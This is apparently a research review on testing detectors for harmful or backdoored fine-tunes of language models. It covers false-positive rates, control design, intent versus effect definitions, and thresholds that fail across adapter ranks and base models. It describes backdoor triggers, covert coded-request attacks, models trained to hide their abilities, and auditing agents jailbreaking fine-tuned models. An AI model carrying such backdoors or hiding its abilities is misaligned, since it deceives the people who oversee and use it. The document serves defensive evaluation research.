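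The protein control tests a specialist job in a sensitive field. Each example gives a protein sequence and the diseases associated with it. The control received high scores because the agent took the data for false medical information. In the sample audit, the original model answered such questions at length and expressed uncertainty, while the fine-tuned model gave a short, definite answer, as it had been trained to. A biologist with access to the source database could have checked whether the answers were right, but the agent had no tool for that. In the sample report, the agent also complained, more seriously, that the model answered some questions about weapons framed as protein analysis. Egler and colleagues accept that some of the high scores for benign models were justified, so these may not have been false alarms.

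The sample scores show how much the choice of controls can matter. In the reports, six of the eight attacks scored 9, the insecure-code attack scored 8 and subliminal learning scored 6.

| Threshold | Ordinary controls flagged | Unusual controls flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |
| 6 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 8 of 8 |
| 8 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 8 |
| 9 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 8 |

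A tester with only Alpaca and HelpSteer as controls would have had no reason to set the threshold above 4, where the detector seems perfect. But that threshold flags all the unusual controls. These thirteen reports were chosen as illustrations, so they can't establish real error rates, and the groups overlapped much more across the full set of audits. The reports do show how a threshold that looks safe on ordinary data can fail on other benign fine-tunes.

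Several attacks still have no matching control. None of the five controls has a harmless trigger, such as a code word that switches a customer's model to a different output format. The set also lacks harmless versions of the coded attacks and the number sequences, although an unmodified model could easily have written harmless number sequences.

### Sensitivity to attacks and false alarms

Egler and colleagues also ran the agent on OpenAI's o3 and the open-weight Qwen 2.5 72B, giving these and Claude Sonnet 4 only the training file and model queries. Claude Sonnet 4 gave attacks high scores most often, but it also gave high scores to more benign fine-tunes than the others did. Qwen gave benign fine-tunes low scores, largely because it was bad at getting harmful behaviour out of any model, including the adversarial ones. The results for o3 fell in between.

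When each model's threshold allowed a 1% FPR, Claude's detection rate was 20.3% and o3's was 16.6%, a small difference of about six audits in 160. Much of Claude's apparent advantage therefore came from a tendency to give higher scores, and only the benign controls showed this. All three models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind current ones, so their ranking matters less now than the trade-off between detection and false positives.

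*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off in a very different tool, a LoRA adapter trained to make a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on nine models covertly trained to answer coded harmful requests. A summary of each model's descriptions listed five guesses, and in 57.8% of runs one of them was right. All nine models were attacks, so the test gives no false-positive rate. Shenoy and colleagues list false positives as a limitation, because the adapter tends to report behaviours from its own training in models that don't have them.

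In another test, the researchers used controls that resembled the target. With the adapter attached, two models that had learned to hide their abilities described this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, and models with other hidden faults did so in 15.8%. This is a hard comparison because both groups had hidden faults to report. The researchers also found a drawback to including a set of benign fine-tunes in the adapter's training, which cut the rate at which it reported misaligned traits in one group of test models from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many examples of benign helpfulness biased the adapter against reporting anything harmful.

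### Controls that share an attack's vocabulary

Bulut's study of weight summaries is the most systematic attempt at matched controls. Its backdoored models redirected web requests to ".invalid" addresses when given a trigger phrase, and the reviewer was GPT-6 Astra. The study included two groups of 320 clean models that share this vocabulary, to test whether the reviewer merely spots an odd word that the summary picked up from the training data.

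In the first group, a third of the web-programming tasks ask for a ".invalid" address, whether or not they contain the trigger phrase. In the second, the tasks ask for it exactly when they contain the trigger phrase. Bulut also made smaller sets in which a clean model of the second kind had the same training answers, word for word, as a backdoored partner, which seems about as close to an attack as benign training data can get. Only the tasks differed, so the clean model learned to use the requested address and the backdoored model learned to replace it.

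These groups had few false alarms (2 and 3, against 7 among the 320 plain clean models), mostly because the word "invalid" appeared in only 2 of the 736 summaries of such models. The likely reason is that the base model already wrote such addresses when asked, in 300 of 300 trials, so the extra training data taught the clean models nothing new and left little trace in their weights. The reviewer never sees the training data, so these models tested it no differently than plain controls did. Whether the reviewer could tell an innocent use of the word from a backdoor remains untested.

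This suggests that such controls should resemble the attack in whatever evidence the detector examines. For example, a benign dataset that shares the attack's vocabulary is a hard test for a filter that reads training files, but it may not test a detector that reads weights.

Two smaller experiments in the same study meet this requirement better. In one, Bulut trained models to follow a harmless hidden rule: when given the trigger phrase, they renamed a variable or added a routine header to a web request. The models learned the rule, and 12 of the 16 summaries showed some sign of it. The reviewer flagged none of the 16 models. In four cases it listed the harmless rule, or something close to it, as its first finding and still gave a security score of 10 or less out of 100. With only 16 models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%, but this experiment is better evidence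 than the two groups of 320 that the reviewer distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones.

The other experiment changed only the brief, a short statement of what the fine-tune is supposed to do, which the reviewer reads with each summary. When Bulut changed the brief to describe the move to ".invalid" addresses as intended, the reviewer flagged 1 of the 47 backdoored models instead of 40. When the brief allowed a move to some other address, it flagged 42. No control could match an attack more closely, since the weights are identical and only the customer's wishes differ. In Bulut's scenario, a buyer writes the brief and checks a supplier's work against it. A fine-tuning provider can't rely on this method in the same way, because the customer would write the brief and an attacker could declare the backdoor to be intended.

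Resemblance to an attack doesn't seem to have caused the false alarms. None of the 12 clean models that the reviewer flagged across the three large groups had the word "invalid" in its summary. In most cases, the reviewer read too much into an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", that the summary linked to part of a web address. The plain group had the most false alarms, with 7 in 320 compared with 2 or 3 in 320 for the other groups, but that difference could easily be chance. This detector seems no more likely to falsely flag unusual customers than ordinary ones, at least when their jobs are unusual only in vocabulary.

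### The same prompts with different answers

Another way to isolate the harmful part is to keep the harmful prompts and change the answers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, trained models in pairs, giving both models in a pair the same harmful prompts and harmless examples, in the same order and with the same settings. One learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other learned to refuse them.

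Their detector, TRACE, compares a model's weight change with those of reference models. It works in four steps:

1. Train reference models on harmful compliance only, on refusals only and on ordinary data only, and record how far each moved from the base model's weights.
2. Average the weight changes within each group, then average the refusal and ordinary results into a single harmless reference.
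3. Find the mixture of the harmful and harmless references that comes closest to the weight change of the model under test. Call the two amounts γ_C and γ_N; neither can be negative.
4. Compute the score, γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N).

If the closest mixture has three parts of the harmful reference to one part of the harmless one, the score is 0.75. Bao and colleagues compared TRACE with five other methods, first on controls trained on chat, school mathematics and short programming tasks, and then on the matched refusal models. The results are AUROCs averaged over four base models:

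| What the detector uses | Ordinary controls | Matched refusal controls |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight change | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Spectral statistics of the adapter | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Main directions of the weight change | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Classifier trained on adapter weights (PEFTGuard) | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Changes in activations (CANARY) | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Position between references (TRACE) | 0.91 | 0.99 |

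PEFTGuard, a method designed to find backdoors, seemed merely useless with ordinary controls. With matched controls, its AUROC was 0.15, which means it scored the refusal model higher than the harmful one in about 85% of comparisons. This may be because the refusals followed a fixed pattern, and backdoor detectors look for models that have learned a fixed response. A provider using such a detector would be most likely to block customers trying to make their models safer.

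For TRACE, the matched controls were easier to tell apart from attacks than the ordinary ones were. That makes sense because refusal models form part of its harmless reference, and training a model to refuse moves its score away from the harmful end. So a control can share every prompt with an attack and still be easy to distinguish from it. A harder test for TRACE might be a model that learns to label harmful requests or summarise them for human moderators, because it would handle the same material without learning to refuse.

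### Hard controls and ordinary traffic

Critics point out that a test set of only hard cases will overstate the false-positive rate (FPR) that a provider sees. Three of the five controls Egler and colleagues used are unusual, and it is very unlikely that 60% of honest jobs are. With the error rates from the earlier example, a test set with that mixture would give an FPR of about 30%, while a provider with 5% unusual jobs would see 2.6%. A provider that expected a 30% FPR might raise its threshold until the detector missed most attacks, or decide not to use the detector.

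There is also no natural point to stop making the controls harder. An attacker could copy the educational code dataset, including its stated reasons, and train a model identical to the honest customer's. No detector that uses only the data and the model could tell the two apart. An error on such a control reflects the limits of the evidence, and counting it against the detector makes every detector look bad.

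The usual reply is that researchers can report each group separately instead of choosing a single mixture. Bulut reports one rate for plain clean models and one for each of the two groups that share the attack's vocabulary. A provider that knows roughly what share of its jobs is unusual can then use these rates in the formula to estimate its own FPR. Customers with protein data can look up the rate for jobs like theirs, which matters more to them than the average.

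Even a low pooled false-positive rate (FPR) hides which controls caused the false alarms. In the main result of Egler and colleagues, one of 100 benign audits raised a false alarm, so the FPR was 5% for one of the five controls and zero for the other four. A provider would want to know whether that control was Alpaca or the protein data.

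## Whether flagging a benign fine-tune that weakened safeguards is an error

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests. A detector that flags such a model is detecting a real problem, even though the customer did nothing wrong. Whether the alarm counts as a false positive depends on whether "benign" describes the training data or the resulting model.

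If "benign" refers to the customer's intent, every alarm on an honest customer's fine-tuning job is false. If it refers to the effect on the model, an alarm is false only when the safeguards are still about as strong as before fine-tuning.

The intent definition suits a tool meant to catch attackers. It is easy to apply in a study because researchers who make their own controls know they meant no harm. It also measures how often the provider stops honest customers, which is what those customers care about. The main argument for the effect definition is that an attacker and an honest customer can submit the same file, as with the educational code dataset, and the resulting model is equally dangerous either way.

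Egler and colleagues mixed the two definitions. They required that a detector not disrupt legitimate customers, but made an exception for fine-tunes that turn out harmful by accident. Their agent's instructions also concern a fine-tune's effect. But they calculated false-positive rates by intent, counting any alarm on the five benign fine-tunes as an error. The eight attacks don't raise this problem because they all worked, so they are harmful by both definitions.

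### Alpaca and Dolly in 2023

The dispute goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested whether honest customers could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and on Dolly.

Their versions of the datasets leave out safety-related questions, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), which reused the data. Such questions, paired with safe answers, can act as a little safety training and hide part of the loss of safety. The filter removed very little from Dolly, leaving 14,624 of about 15,000 entries.

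After each model had trained for one pass over the data, Qi and colleagues gave it 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policy prohibits. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
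| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates for the same model differ slightly because each dataset had its own system prompt. Deliberate attacks that trained on 100 harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate much further, to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama. A detector could therefore use harmfulness rates to separate these attacks from the Alpaca and Dolly fine-tunes, but a tester who judges fine-tunes by their effect could not call the Alpaca and Dolly models harmless.

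Larger learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally made the loss worse. Adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca cut the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8% to about 20–22%. Two testers who both report "Alpaca" as a control could therefore have models with quite different safeguards, particularly if only one removed the safety-related questions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that the choice of benign examples also changed how much safety a model lost, though even the mildest selection weakened refusals considerably.

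### How far the effect persists in newer models

In the largest recent measurement, Cao and colleagues tested 138 benign fine-tunes of eight open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion weights, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They gave each model 288 harmful requests and had another language model judge the answers. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests that a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 fine-tunes.

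The type of data made a large difference. Among the LoRA fine-tunes of the seven standard models (the eighth uses only part of its weights at a time), Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21, Dolly in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. Compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. The medical exam questions of MedQA never weakened refusal, and the mathematics problems of GSM8K did so in only one model. Training all the weights instead of an adapter weakened refusal more. All 18 models trained this way complied with between 41% and 84% of the harmful requests, compared with at most 3.1% for their original models.

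Alpaca and Dolly weakened refusals more than the other three datasets in the study, even though their content is harmless. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use ordinary instruction data because it seems safe and uncontroversial.

Fine-tunes that look more like real customers' jobs can lose safeguards too. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model as a clinical assistant on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions barely changed. They also trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate fell by only 4 points on general safety tests, but it fell from 8.3% to zero on prompts designed to draw out discriminatory lending. The original model already refused few of those prompts, and the percentages fit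 a set of 24, which would mean refusals fell from two to none. The share of answers that used a protected characteristic such as sex or religion as a reason rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, which is stronger evidence of a change that the general tests missed.

The loss can also be limited to one language. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful prompts, up from 5.2% before training, but they detected no change in English. The rise was about as large when they left Korean out of the training data. A tester who checked only English, or only the languages in the training data, could have recorded the model's safeguards as intact.

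Results for closed models are milder. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service, and on average it became safer. They suspect that OpenAI added safeguards during or after training, and an outside researcher can't separate the effect of those safeguards from the effect of the data. Egler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Alpaca, and in one audit 7.33% of its answers to the benchmark's harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 5.33% for the original model.

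The 2023 finding therefore still holds for open-weight models of moderate size trained on general instruction data. The effect is much weaker for narrow tasks with fixed answers, and it was small or absent in the closed models. All of these models are much less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026, in which the effect may be larger or smaller.

### Unstable scores and uncertain labels

A tester who judges controls by their effect has to decide which ones have weakened safeguards, usually by comparing safety scores before and after fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues studied how stable such scores are. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal-sized sets from Alpaca and Dolly for five passes, saving the model after each pass. They did each run with five random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Together with runs on answers written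 by the Llama model itself, this gave 150 saved models.

They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories, where the score is the share of instructions the model carries out. Training on Alpaca or Dolly raised the score substantially in every case, but by varying amounts. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 instructions.

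Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model repeatedly, because chat models usually generate text with some randomness. The variation was generally larger after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned model refused to write a racist message on one attempt and wrote it on another.

Fine-tuning with different seeds produces different models, and one may really be safer than another. A tester therefore can't apply a published result for Alpaca to a new Alpaca fine-tune. In the study by Cao and colleagues, models that differed only in seed had compliance rates that differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds crossed the 10-point line and others did not.

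Variation between repeated tests makes even a single model's label uncertain. Suppose a control's true rise in harmful answers is 8 points, but any one test can be off by 4 points in either direction. With a cutoff of 10, the tester might label the control intact after one test and weakened after the next. If the detector flags it, the flag counts as a false positive under the first label and a correct detection under the second, although neither the model nor the detector has changed.

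Errors by the classifier that judges the answers add to the uncertainty. Nikkumbh and colleagues asked native Korean speakers to read answers from before and after fine-tuning without knowing which were which. For one fine-tuned model, the classifier measured a rise of 14.1 points in harmful answers, while three readers from outside the team found rises of 10.4, 9.6 and 6.0. With a 10-point cutoff, this model would count as weakened based on the classifier's result or one reader's, but not the other two readers'. The classifier also flagged the fine-tuned models' Korean answers to harmless prompts 5.5 points more often than answers from before fine-tuning, so it was probably reacting in part to a change in style.

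Narrow training can cause more severe judging errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on tasks that included multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of these answers as unsafe even though they were no help to anyone. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the choice of benchmark or judge could change whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model less safe.

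An experiment by Fraser and colleagues suggests a way to make controls with fewer disputed labels. They kept the Alpaca or Dolly questions but trained the Llama model on its own answers, and it lost much less safety than when trained on the original answers. A model trained this way has been fine-tuned and is more likely to count as benign by both definitions. It would be a useful extra control, but it would poorly represent real customers' fine-tunes, because customers are unlikely to pay to train a model on its own answers.

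### The audit of the Alpaca model

In one audit of their Alpaca fine-tune, Egler and colleagues found direct evidence of a weakened safeguard. The auditing agent sent the same disguised harmful request to the original GPT-4.1 and the fine-tuned model. The original model detected the disguise and refused, but the fine-tuned model answered with a list of ways to damage property.

An alarm based on this exchange would be false if judged by intent, since Alpaca is an ordinary dataset and the researchers weren't trying to weaken the model. The original model refused the same request, so the alarm would have some support if judged by effect. That support is weak, because the answer only listed eight generic items, such as graffiti and theft, with no instructions. In the separate audit where the harmful rate rose from 5.33% to 7.33%, the increase was only six or seven answers, and the agent considered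 most of the harmful answers borderline, such as stock predictions presented as fact.

The researchers concluded that "a strong auditor can jailbreak a benign model", meaning it can get the model to answer requests it should refuse. They described this as a limitation of how they formulated the problem. This finding also rules out the simplest effect definition, under which one harmful answer makes an alarm correct. A more skilful auditor would then have fewer false alarms just because it could find a harmful answer in almost any model, probably including the original. A workable definition has to compare the fine-tuned model with its original on the same prompts, using enough of them to show a difference in how often the two models give harmful answers.

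### What to do with weakened controls

An example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose a tester makes 100 benign controls and finds that ten have weakened safeguards. The detector flags nine controls, eight of which have weakened safeguards.

| Controls | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards weakened | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safeguards intact | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| All | 9 | 91 | 100 |

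If false alarms are defined by the user's intent, all nine alarms are false, and the FPR is 9 out of 100, or 9%. If they are defined by the fine-tune's effect, only the alarm on a model with intact safeguards is false, and the FPR is 1 out of 90, or 1.1%. A provider that saw these figures in separate reports might well think they described two detectors, one eight times better than the other.

The easiest remedy is to drop the ten weakened controls. This also gives an FPR of 1.1%, but it makes the detector look better than it is by removing the models that caused eight of the nine alarms. Honest customers will keep submitting jobs like those, and the report would no longer show how often the detector flags them. Dropping controls can also change what data the test covers. If Cao and colleagues had used their models as controls and dropped the 84 with weakened refusals, they would have lost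 all 30 Alpaca fine-tunes. Of the 54 models left, 45 were trained on mathematics problems or medical exam questions.

A better remedy is to keep every control and use a behaviour test to relabel the weakened ones. The tester should fix the prompts, languages, judge, number of repeats and cutoff before seeing the detector's scores. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to keep looking for a test that the flagged models fail, and the Alpaca audit suggests that there usually is one. Nikkumbh and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance and published the checks that failed. Readers can see, for example, that the classifier fell short of the required 80% agreement with human labels in Swahili, and can discount the Swahili results.

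The tester also has to apply the behaviour test to every control. Testing only the nine flagged models would reveal the eight correct alarms but not the two weakened models that the detector missed. The prompts should cover a broad range of topics, because Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning consistently did more damage in some categories, including malware and fraud, and the lending model's worst failures appeared only on prompts about lending. A check for incoherent answers would catch the single-letter replies that Llama Guard misclassified.

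Ideally, the detector should not be able to run the behaviour test used to label the controls. Egler and colleagues' agent can run the 330-prompt benchmark from the 2023 study. If a tester labelled the controls with the same benchmark, the agent could base its score on the evidence behind the label, and the score and label would agree partly for that reason.

The frozen probes of Cao and colleagues could provide a second check that doesn't require judging any answers. The gap between a probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests, measured just before the model began its answer, shrank more in fine-tunes that had lost more of their refusals. Among fine-tunes of the same original model, the correlation between the remaining gap and the rise in harmful compliance was between −0.69 and −0.93. But the gaps aren't comparable across original models, so a tester would need a separate cutoff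 for each.

Even with a good test, a few wrong labels can change the FPR by effect substantially. If a retest showed that three of the eight flagged models labelled as weakened in the hypothetical example were actually intact, the FPR by effect would rise from 1.1% to 4 out of 93, or 4.3%. The FPR by intent would still be 9%, because it doesn't depend on the behaviour test.

Relabelling can also distort the detection rate. Suppose the same detector catches 50 of 100 attacks and flags eight of the ten weakened controls. If the tester moves those ten controls into the adversarial group, the detection rate rises to 58 out of 110, or about 53%, although the detector hasn't caught any more attacks. It makes more sense to keep weakened controls as a third group and report their rate separately.

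The most informative remedy is to report results under both definitions, as in the table above. The models of Cao and colleagues show why the effect definition is not enough by itself. A crude detector that flags every model trained on Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca, without examining the model, would flag 90 of the 138 fine-tunes, an FPR of 65% by intent. By effect, it would catch 81 of the 84 weakened models and wrongly flag 9 of the 54 intact ones, an FPR of about 17%. The effect figures make the detector look fairly capable, but a provider that used it would block most of these benign fine-tunes.

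Which rate matters more depends on what the provider does after an alarm. If it bans the customer or treats the job as an attack, the FPR by intent matters more, because a customer whose model was weakened may still have acted honestly. If it only holds the model back and explains the problem, the FPR by effect is closer to the share of intact models that would be held back needlessly. The customer may welcome the warning, since some of the damage is repairable. Seth and colleagues raised the clinical assistant's refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0% with a method that adjusts a fine-tuned model's weights layer by layer. The repair took less than five seconds and did not lower the model's score on medical exam questions.

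## Whether a threshold set on some fine-tunes holds for others

Developers set a detector's threshold on the fine-tunes they have, but a provider applies it to customers' jobs, which may use another base model, a lower learning rate or a longer run. Such a job can score above the threshold even if its data are harmless, because many scores depend on the training recipe as well as on what the model learned.

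Changing the recipe may move all the scores up or down together, so that attacks still score higher than harmless fine-tunes made the same way. The old threshold is then wrong, but a new one will work. The change may also make the two groups' scores overlap, in which case no threshold will separate them. An AUROC measured on a single recipe doesn't show whether either problem will occur with another.

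### Adapter rank

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, set a threshold at one adapter rank and tested it at two others. The adapters make a small Qwen model label each message as a prompt-injection attack or as benign. The clean adapters were trained on 546 ordinary examples. The poisoned ones were trained on the same examples plus 15 to 24 more at rank 16, or 25 more at the other two ranks. The added examples taught them to label any attack that came with a trigger phrase as benign.

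The detector reads only the weights. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, it computes

size of change = ‖ΔW‖ / √(number of entries in the matrix)

where ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm, so the result is the typical change to a single weight. The score is the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, which is high when an adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

With rank-16 adapters on a model with 1.5 billion weights, this score separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones perfectly. Lelle put the threshold at the highest clean score, although the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above it. Lelle then trained three clean and three poisoned adapters at rank 8, and as many at rank 32, with the other settings unchanged. These are the results with the rank-16 threshold, with scores in units of 10⁻⁵:

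| Adapter rank | Clean scores | Poisoned scores | Clean flagged | Poisoned flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A provider that used this threshold on rank-32 adapters would block every honest customer. Clean adapters scored about 2.5 units higher at rank 16 than at rank 8, while poisoning a rank-16 adapter raised its score by only about 0.5. The score therefore depends much more on an adapter's rank than on whether it has a backdoor. Within each rank the AUROC is 1.00, but a tester who pooled all 46 adapters would get 0.69, because the clean rank-32 adapters score higher than every poisoned adapter of lower rank.

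Since the scores had only shifted, setting a new threshold for each rank separates the poisoned and clean adapters again, at 8.13 for rank 8 and 12.81 for rank 32. The rank is easy to find because the adapter's configuration file records it. The evidence for the new thresholds is thin, though, because three poisoned adapters would all outscore three clean ones by chance one time in 20.

Estimating a threshold for a rank that nobody has calibrated would be riskier. The rank-16 scores lie roughly midway between the others, so a tester without any rank-16 adapters might have used the midpoint of the other two thresholds, 10.47. That would have caught all 30 poisoned adapters, but it would also have flagged at least one of the four clean ones (score 10.52). This kind of estimate is too imprecise for a margin of 1%.

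Some other weight statistics depend on rank by definition. In the adapter detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the spectral entropy of a rank-r adapter is at most ln r, or 2.08 at rank 8 and 2.77 at rank 16. A harmless rank-8 adapter may therefore look more like a backdoor than a harmless rank-16 one.

### Base model and random seed

Changing the base model caused a worse problem. Lelle repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, and the AUROC fell to 0.65. Every score was between 5.7 and 6.5, so the old threshold would have flagged none of the adapters. A new threshold would not have helped much, because the clean and poisoned scores overlapped.

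Most of the variation came from the random seed. Every adapter, clean or poisoned, scored between 5.73 and 6.00 with one seed and between 6.14 and 6.42 with two others. Poisoning had raised the average score by about four standard deviations of the clean scores on the smaller model, but raised it by only about a quarter of a standard deviation on the larger one.

Weaker attacks may explain part of the fall, since some of the 7-billion-weight adapters were trained on only three or five poisoned examples and their backdoors usually failed. But the backdoors in the three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples worked 96% of the time, and those adapters had the same average score as the clean ones.

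Adding clean adapters would not restore the separation. It can only raise a threshold set at the highest clean score, which lowers the detection rate further. Lelle tried 19 weight statistics on the larger model, and the best had an AUROC of 0.70. With no false alarms, it caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters.

On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the original score did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. Using the average size of the changes instead of their standard deviation separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones perfectly. A new base model may therefore need a new statistic as well as a new threshold. But when 19 statistics are compared on only six adapters, there is a fair chance that the best one separates them by luck, so the choice needs to be confirmed on new adapters.

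### A threshold on behaviour

Lelle also built a detector that tests the adapter's behavior rather than its weights. It puts about 20 phrases, one at a time, in front of injection attempts and measures how often the adapter wrongly passes the attempts. The score is the highest error rate for any phrase minus the average over all phrases. A backdoor produces a high score if one of the phrases is close enough to its trigger to activate it.

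On the 1.5-billion-weight model, a threshold of 0.025 caught all 30 poisoned adapters and flagged none of the four clean ones, even without the exact trigger among the phrases. The same threshold then worked on both of the other base models:

| Base model | Clean adapter | Poisoned adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 0.016 | 0.382–0.847 (six adapters) |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 0.012 | 0.168–0.603 (three adapters) |

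This threshold should carry over better than a weight threshold because an error rate runs from 0 to 1 on any model, while the size of a weight change has no common scale. A clean adapter that has learned its task should also make few errors, whatever its size.

The results are better evidence that detection carries over than that the false-positive rate does, because each new base model had only one clean adapter. In a later experiment on the original model with a different trigger, one clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, which is above the threshold and would have been a false alarm. That experiment used more than 40 phrases, and the worst of 40 error rates tends to be higher than the worst of 20. The test set also has only 60 injection attempts, so two errors with a single phrase give a rate of 0.033, which is enough to cross the threshold if the adapter makes almost no errors with the others.

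Lelle expects the thresholds to rise when someone tests more clean adapters. All the adapters also perform the same task, which has a right answer for every message. A provider would need a different test for a customer whose model writes product descriptions, and could not use these results to set that test's threshold.

### How far harmless training moves a model

Two other 2026 studies of model weights trained harmless models for comparison, and their measurements show roughly how much a score can change without any attack.

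In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on the same harmless software-engineering conversations, with the same adapter settings and number of passes. They compared each matrix in the fine-tuned models with the same matrix in the base model using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest difference, at any value, between the share of weights below that value in one model and the share below it in the other. The highest result for any matrix was 0.0030 on the smaller model and 0.0280 on the larger one, about nine times as high.

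No single score threshold could work for both model sizes. The poisoned version of the smaller model scored 0.0067, and any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the harmless version of the larger model. Pallakonda and colleagues divide a suspect model's score by that of a harmless model trained with the same recipe. Their poisoned models had ratios of 2.20 on the smaller base and 1.46 on the larger, and they suggest a ratio threshold of 1.3.

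Even this ratio depends on training length. The poisoned models trained for 398 steps and the harmless ones for 200, because the poisoned dataset was about twice as large. When Pallakonda and colleagues compared the models at about 200 steps each, the ratio on the larger base model fell to 1.25, below their threshold. For that model, they therefore rely on a second measurement, of activations. They made only one harmless model of each size. They say their thresholds apply only to this recipe, and they have not tested what happens when the recipes don't match.

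Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, used a score that should be less sensitive to the overall size of a change. It measures how many standard deviations the largest row change in a weight matrix is above the average row change, and the detector flags anything above 3. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, a backdoored LoRA fine-tune scored 14.64 and a harmless one scored 14.08, although the harmless one was trained on half as many examples.

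The threshold of 3 was unlikely to work for the highest score among so many rows. If the sizes of the changes followed a bell curve, about 13 rows in 10,000 would exceed 3 by chance, and a model of this size has far more than 10,000 rows. A threshold between 14.08 and 14.64 would separate these two models, but it would be based on one fine-tune of each kind.

Harmless training also changes a model's outputs. Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice on the same Wikipedia text, with the same settings but different seeds, and compared the models using KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-word probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The divergence averaged 0.057 between the two fine-tuned models and 0.862 between the original model and a fine-tuned one. Tanveer considers a model barely changed if the divergence is below 0.01. A detector with a threshold of 0.01 would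 flag this harmless fine-tune, and even the difference between the two seeds exceeds that threshold.

### Scoring a model against clean fine-tunes

If harmless training moves every score, one solution is to measure how much it usually moves them and look for anything beyond that. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this for each token, meaning each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. The aim is to find a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method has five steps:

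1. Subtract the weights of a clean reference fine-tune from those of the suspect.
2. For each token, apply this difference to the token's usual representation in an early layer, and measure the size of the result. This is the token's raw score, σ.
3. Compute the same score for every pair of clean fine-tunes in a small collection. Five clean models give ten pairs, and so ten scores per token, with an average μ and a standard deviation s.
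4. Convert the suspect's raw score to a standard score, z = (σ − μ) / s.
5. Take each token's highest z across the early layers, and rank the tokens.

Suppose a token has a raw score of 50 in the suspect, and the clean pairs average 48 with a standard deviation of 4, so its z is 0.5. Another token has a raw score of 20, but the clean pairs average 8 with a standard deviation of 2, so its z is 6. The first token ranks higher by raw score, but the second token's score is much more unusual relative to the clean pairs.

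Khilar found that the raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. A token that scores high in one fine-tune therefore usually scores high in the next, because much of the score comes from the shared base model. Khilar also tested both raw and standard scores on three backdoored models, and found a trigger token in all three using the standard scores but in none using the raw scores.

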